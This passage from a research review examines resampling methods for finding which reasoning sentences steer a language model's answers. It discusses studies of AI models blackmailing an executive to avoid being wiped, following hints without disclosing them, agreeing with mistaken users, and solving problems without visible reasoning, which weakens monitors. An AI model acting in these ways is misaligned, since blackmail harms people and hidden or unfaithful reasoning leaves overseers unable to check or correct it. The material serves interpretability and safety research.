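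A sentence's attention score also depends on its position. A token's attention weights add up to one, so each sentence gets less when more sentences draw attention. The paper gives the example of a trace with two widely attended sentences by sentence 20, each getting half of the attention, and ten by sentence 100, each getting a tenth. This lowers the scores of late sentences, but late sentences are also closer on average to the text that follows them, which raises their scores. There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. If the resampling effects also vary with position, the two methods could agree slightly because of position alone, without detecting anything in common about what the sentences do.

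Bogdan and colleagues say that exploratory checks gave no sign that position invalidates their findings, but they still list it as a confound. Their only correction for it was to ignore the closest sentences. Position also affects the comparison of categories. Self-checking sentences tend to come in the second half of a trace, so position could be inflating or reducing their high receiver-head scores.

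These figures are too weak to show that the methods converge on the same sentences. The methods agree more on which kinds of sentence matter, since both resampling and receiver heads rank planning and uncertainty management above calculation and fact retrieval.

### Links across problems and subjects

The October 2025 revision uses the links between sentences to predict a problem's difficulty and to compare sequential with diffuse reasoning across subjects. Reasoning is sequential when each sentence depends mainly on the few before it, as in a long calculation, and diffuse when a sentence depends on others scattered through the trace, as when someone weighs several considerations at once.

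Comparing patterns of links across many traces is in one respect easier than finding anchors. Errors in individual links can average out, so even a noisy measure can reveal a difference between, say, law and mathematics. Systematic errors remain, however. Harder problems usually lead to longer traces, which have more room for distant links, so predictions of difficulty from links need to be more accurate than predictions from length alone. Comparing sequential with diffuse reasoning also requires a measure that is equally reliable for near and distant links. The two ways of measuring links agree better for nearby sentences, which suggests that distant links are harder to measure.

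Wei and colleagues estimate links with less computation using AttriCoT, from their paper on local causal attribution. They divide a trace into units and build a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify how each variable depends on others. They then estimate how much each unit contributes to later ones, as a parameter in these equations. Attention suppression needs a similar number of forward passes but also requires access to the language model's attention heads, whereas AttriCoT is a black-box method that uses the probabilities the model assigns to text.

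Wei's team tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models and five datasets using perturbation curves, which track how a model's output changes as one disturbs more units in order of estimated importance. If the estimates are good, disturbing the top-ranked units should have the largest effect. AttriCoT's estimates matched the models' behaviour better than the alternatives' did. The structure of the reasoning also differed notably between models and between domains. This supports the revision's claim that subjects differ, and it is a reason to be cautious about generalising from two models and ten mathematics problems.

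*Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* maps links between steps with Step-Saliency, a method that combines attention weights with gradients. The gradients measure how much the output would change if an attention weight changed slightly, which partly addresses the objection that a head can attend to a sentence without using it. The maps revealed two recurring failures in several models. In the shallow layers, the model sometimes focused too much on the current step and barely used earlier ones. In the deep layers, the influence of the reasoning gradually faded, and the closing summary drew increasingly on itself and the last few steps. An early plan or correction may then have little direct influence on the summary, even if it strongly shaped the steps in between.

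## Later tests on other tasks and on unfaithful reasoning

The evidence that sentences expressing plans and doubts steer a model's reasoning came from ten mathematics problems. Later studies applied related methods to court cases, a scenario that can lead models to blackmail someone, and questions where a hint or a user pushes the model toward a wrong answer.

### Court cases

The legal-reasoning study mentioned earlier was a five-day project by JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz at the end of a training course in 2026. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 92 fictional criminal cases and asked models for a verdict of guilty or innocent. In one case, police find 47 grams of cocaine in a man's flat. The law presumes that anyone with more than 28 grams intends to sell it, but he says he bought in bulk for himself. The team concentrated on 18 ambiguous cases, in which ten runs of the model had split seven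 to three or more evenly.

With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 100 rollouts per case, replacing certain sentences shifted the results by 40 to 100 percentage points. Most of these anchors recalled facts of the case, and few stated plans or doubts. The team suggests that a verdict depends on pulling many facts together, while mathematics depends more on planning. That is plausible, but the models also wrote many sentences that recalled facts. If most sentences recall facts, most anchors probably will too, even if a plan is more likely to be an anchor than a fact is. Comparing the average importance of each category, as Bogdan's team did, would show which explanation is right.

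In a smaller Qwen model, attention correlated only weakly with importance (r = 0.23). This figure is from five cases with ten rollouts, which gives a verdict rate near 50% a standard error of 16 percentage points, so noise could be hiding a stronger relationship. The team also saw little overlap between the sentences that scored highest on different measures. They contrast this with "high correlations" in the original paper, but those were only about 0.2, so the two sets of results are closer than the team implies. The team resampled with the 70-billion-parameter model but tested sentence-to-sentence links on one with 8 billion, so they could not check whether the methods agree about a single model.

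Under forced answering, the 8-billion-parameter model's leaning shifted back and forth between verdicts, in some cases changing sides late in the trace. In the cocaine case, it moved sharply toward guilty after a sentence about the quantity and paraphernalia, then back to neutral after the next sentence gave the defendant's explanation.

### When a deleted idea comes back

Resampling can miss an important sentence if the model soon writes the same thing again. Suppose a researcher replaces a plan, and the model comes up with the same plan two sentences later. The answer stays the same, so the plan looks unimportant. The plan is overdetermined, meaning it would have appeared even without that particular sentence. Counterfactual importance does not solve the problem, because its filter checks only the replacement sentence, not the text after it.

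Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience, the number of times they must resample before its content stops reappearing in the trace. They have the model continue from the sentence's position, then search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If it is close enough, they resample from there and search again, until no close match appears.

They then define a stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, which uses only rollouts where nothing similar to the sentence appears from that point on:

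KL[p(answer | no similar sentence from here on) || p(answer | sentence kept)].

Suppose a model blackmails in 90% of rollouts when its reasoning includes a certain plan, and in 10% when the plan never appears. Suppose also that the plan comes back in 80% of rollouts after it is replaced. The blackmail rate after a replacement is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%, or 74%. Counterfactual importance is 0.10 nats, and counterfactual++ importance is 1.76 nats.

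The stricter measure also has a weakness, because it selects rollouts by what happens later in them. A trace that never mentions threatening someone is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever made the model act differently. Plans therefore score high partly because of this selection. Low scores are more informative, since they mean the model does much the same thing even when an idea never comes up.

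### Blackmail and self-preservation

Macar's team tested this on a scenario adapted from earlier work on "agentic misalignment". The model plays Alex, an AI system with access to a company's email. Alex learns that Kyle Johnson, the chief technology officer, is having an affair and will wipe it at 5 pm. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. For each of four open reasoning models, the researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts at every sentence.

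Self-preservation sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models, although they look like the motive. They disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was also negligible, at about 0.001 to 0.003 nats, while plans scored higher. The self-preservation scores were low even though the labelling instructions put any plan that emphasised survival in that category, which should have raised them.

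This is good evidence that writing such sentences does little to cause the blackmail. It is weaker evidence about the motive, because the emails about the wipe stay in the prompt in every rollout. A model could act to avoid being wiped without writing that it wants to survive. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and do not claim it settles whether current models try to preserve themselves.

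The blackmail scenario also exposes a problem with the original measure, plain counterfactual importance, which was nearly the same for every category of sentence. Plans stood out only under the stricter measure, which favours them, so these results give the claim about planning sentences less independent support than they first appear to.

### Text from outside the model

Researchers often test whether reasoning matters by inserting a sentence into the trace and checking whether the answer changes. Macar and colleagues compared this method with choosing a sentence from the model's own samples. They used sentences that might deter blackmail, such as doubts, ethical concerns or alternatives. They wrote some of the inserted sentences by hand and took others from another model or from the same model in a different context. For the comparison, they sampled many possible next sentences at the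 chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

Sentences the model had not written itself had effects clustered near zero. The model's own sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail altogether. The researchers think a sentence the model would not have written at that point reads as out of place, so the model ignores or corrects it. For example, after a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" in one trace, the model went on discussing Kyle's keycard. When the model itself wrote "However, that's speculative" about a plan to get Kyle's passcode, it moved on to a different plan.

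The second sentence also objects to a particular idea, while the first could refer to anything, so some of the advantage of sampled sentences may come from being more specific. The pattern was less clear in mathematics. The model's own sentences had a slightly larger average effect than handwritten ones, but 32% of them had no effect on the next few lines, compared with 9% of the handwritten ones. The researchers suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context.

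Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found that nine open models also recovered well from much cruder edits. At five points in each trace, they made one of seven changes, such as adding a false mathematical fact, replacing a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia or paraphrasing everything written so far, and then sampled eight continuations. The models usually still reached the right answer. One wrote "Let me refocus" after a passage about slavery appeared in an algebra problem. Early edits did more damage, and the smallest model recovered least well.

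A model's own sentences may still be important despite this robustness. The researchers used only problems that every model had solved, so a single step was less likely to change the result than in the problems Bogdan's team chose. The edits were also mostly text that the models would not have written, and Macar's team found that such text tends to have little effect on models.

The study does support the importance of doubt. Expressions of doubt increased right after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing instead removed much of the hedging, and the models continued in the same assertive style. It also lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems more consistently than any other edit. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the main model in *Thought Anchors*, wrote traces about 62% shorter after a paraphrase. Because paraphrasing changes more than doubt, the researchers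 also tried adding the word "Wait" after each edit on logic problems. The share of problems that the models solved in most attempts usually rose by a few percentage points or less. The largest gain, about 20 points, came when an edit near the start had led the model to an unrelated topic.

### Hints the trace never mentions

A trace can also leave out what influenced the answer. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They found 40 problems on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely, and for each they picked a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first sentence of each trace into a prompt without the hint, had the model continue 100 times, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and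 so on.

The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, even though it had never seen the hint. The increase was usually gradual, which Macar and colleagues summarise in their slides as "no single pivot point". They call this nudged reasoning. The hint slightly changes many choices along the way, such as which facts the model recalls and whether it reconsiders. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

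Thought anchors can explain less when a bias is spread across many sentences. *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, a follow-up by the blogger intentionallydense, reports that on 28 of the problems, the rate of hinted answers rose from 30% with none of the trace copied to 99% with all of it. Spread evenly over 30 sentences, that rise is 2.3 percentage points per sentence. With 100 rollouts, the standard error of a rate near 50% is 5 points, so measuring one sentence at a time could find no anchors in a trace that as a whole decides the answer, and someone who read only the highest-scoring sentences would miss the bias.

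The follow-up copied the same traces into two smaller models and added a control that the original experiment lacked. Both models followed the biased reasoning, but they followed correct reasoning from the 14-billion-parameter model about as readily:

| Model continuing the trace | Hinted answer, none to all of the biased trace | Correct answer, none to all of the correct trace |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 30% to 93% | 33% to 91% |
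| Qwen3-1.7B | 30% to 77% | 36% to 84% |

Qwen3 resisted a trace mostly because it already favoured a different answer, whether or not that answer was right. The transplant therefore shows that models tend to follow the reasoning they are given, and biased reasoning need not be especially persuasive. The gradual rise is still evidence that the hint's influence is spread out, though a trace leading to a correct answer might produce a similar curve.

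Macar's team found similarly small effects when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates. They kept each résumé the same but changed the name to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. They generated 500 traces for each version, resampled once from every sentence, and averaged the effects of sentences with similar meanings. The largest effects were only a few points. Sentences noting that the decision was only whether to interview raised the chance of a yes by up to 7.5 points, and sentences noting that a candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points in one case. Sentences that appeared more often for one group also tended to push the decision in the direction of the overall bias (r = .25).

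The team estimates that differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect. This estimate relies on correlations, so it could include sentences that only report a decision. The team notes that "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always accompanies a rejection but does almost nothing to cause it.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Openly stated pressure may work differently. Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They wrote conversations in which a user shares personal context and then suggests a wrong answer to a school science question. They kept only questions that the model usually answered correctly without this pressure. They resampled every sentence with 20 rollouts and called it an anchor if it changed accuracy by at least 50 percentage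 points. The study covers more than 200,000 rollouts from four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

In one example, a user whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami suggests that tidal waves, not earthquakes and volcanoes, are typical of plate boundaries. The model favours the right answer until the fifth sentence, where it mentions the village and shifts toward the user's suggestion. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 87% of traces that ended with the user's suggestion had at least one anchor, compared with 13% of those that stayed correct. This looks much more like a pivot than anything in the hint experiment. That may be because the hint experiment used only traces that never mentioned the hint, whereas here the model could discuss the user's suggestion openly.

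The number of anchors is hard to reconcile with the definition, however. Duszenko and colleagues report 1,462 sycophantic and 360 correct anchors for this model. If only 87% of the 101 sycophantic traces and 13% of the 408 correct ones had anchors, those traces had about 13 each, in traces that averaged about 20 sentences. Accuracy can fall by 50 points repeatedly only if it recovers in between, so it would have to swing back and forth throughout nearly every one of these traces. The labels may therefore cover more than single decisive sentences.

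The researchers trained probes to recognise anchors from the model's activations. The probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from correct ones with 74% to 85% balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, so guessing would score 50%. But the two kinds of anchor come largely from different traces, so a probe could do well by detecting that a whole trace is going wrong. The probes scored 73% to 78% at distinguishing sycophantic anchors from ordinary sentences, which is closer to what a monitor would need to do. In the Falcon model, a simple text-only classifier beat the probe by 8.7 points.

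Duszenko and colleagues also conclude that sycophancy builds gradually, but they mean something different from the gradual rise in the hint experiment. They trained probes on the end of the prompt and on each of the 30 tokens before an anchor ended, and accuracy rose from 55–68% at the prompt to 73–78% at the anchor. The anchor therefore becomes easier to detect over a sentence or two, most quickly in the last five tokens, but this doesn't show that many sentences each contribute a little to the wrong answer. In the smallest model, about two-thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing was already present at the end of the prompt, so the evidence that sycophancy develops during the reasoning is much stronger for Llama than for that model.

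### Uses, and models that write less down

Macar and colleagues propose using resampling for interpretability and for debugging after the fact, and have released an open-source tool that displays a trace as a graph of linked sentences. Their blackmail study illustrates a third use: checking whether a reason a model gives for an action has any effect on the action. Resampling can also provide labels for training monitors that need less compute. Duszenko and colleagues suggest using their probes to flag a response as the model writes it, then having the model try again from the anchor.

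The method still takes too much computation for live use, as both groups acknowledge. The sycophancy study needed about 200,000 rollouts for 509 traces, and those traces were about a seventh as long as the ones in *Thought Anchors*. All of these experiments used open models, the largest being DeepSeek's R1-0528 from 2025. The method requires the complete trace and a way to continue it from any point, which outside researchers often do not have for leading commercial models.

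More fundamentally, resampling can only test reasoning that the model writes down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) that the ability to oversee models by reading their reasoning might be fragile, and there are now signs that it is weakening. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports similar trends in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster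 than they expected.

The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems without writing any working, including ones that take strong students about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that take those students about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

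Researchers at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. They found that better pretraining and some architectural changes help models solve problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes.

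This means a low thought-anchor score will become harder to interpret. A model that can work out the number of binary digits in 66666 without writing anything may still write a plan to convert it to decimal. Replacing that plan and resampling would correctly show that the answer did not depend on it, but would not identify what determined the answer.
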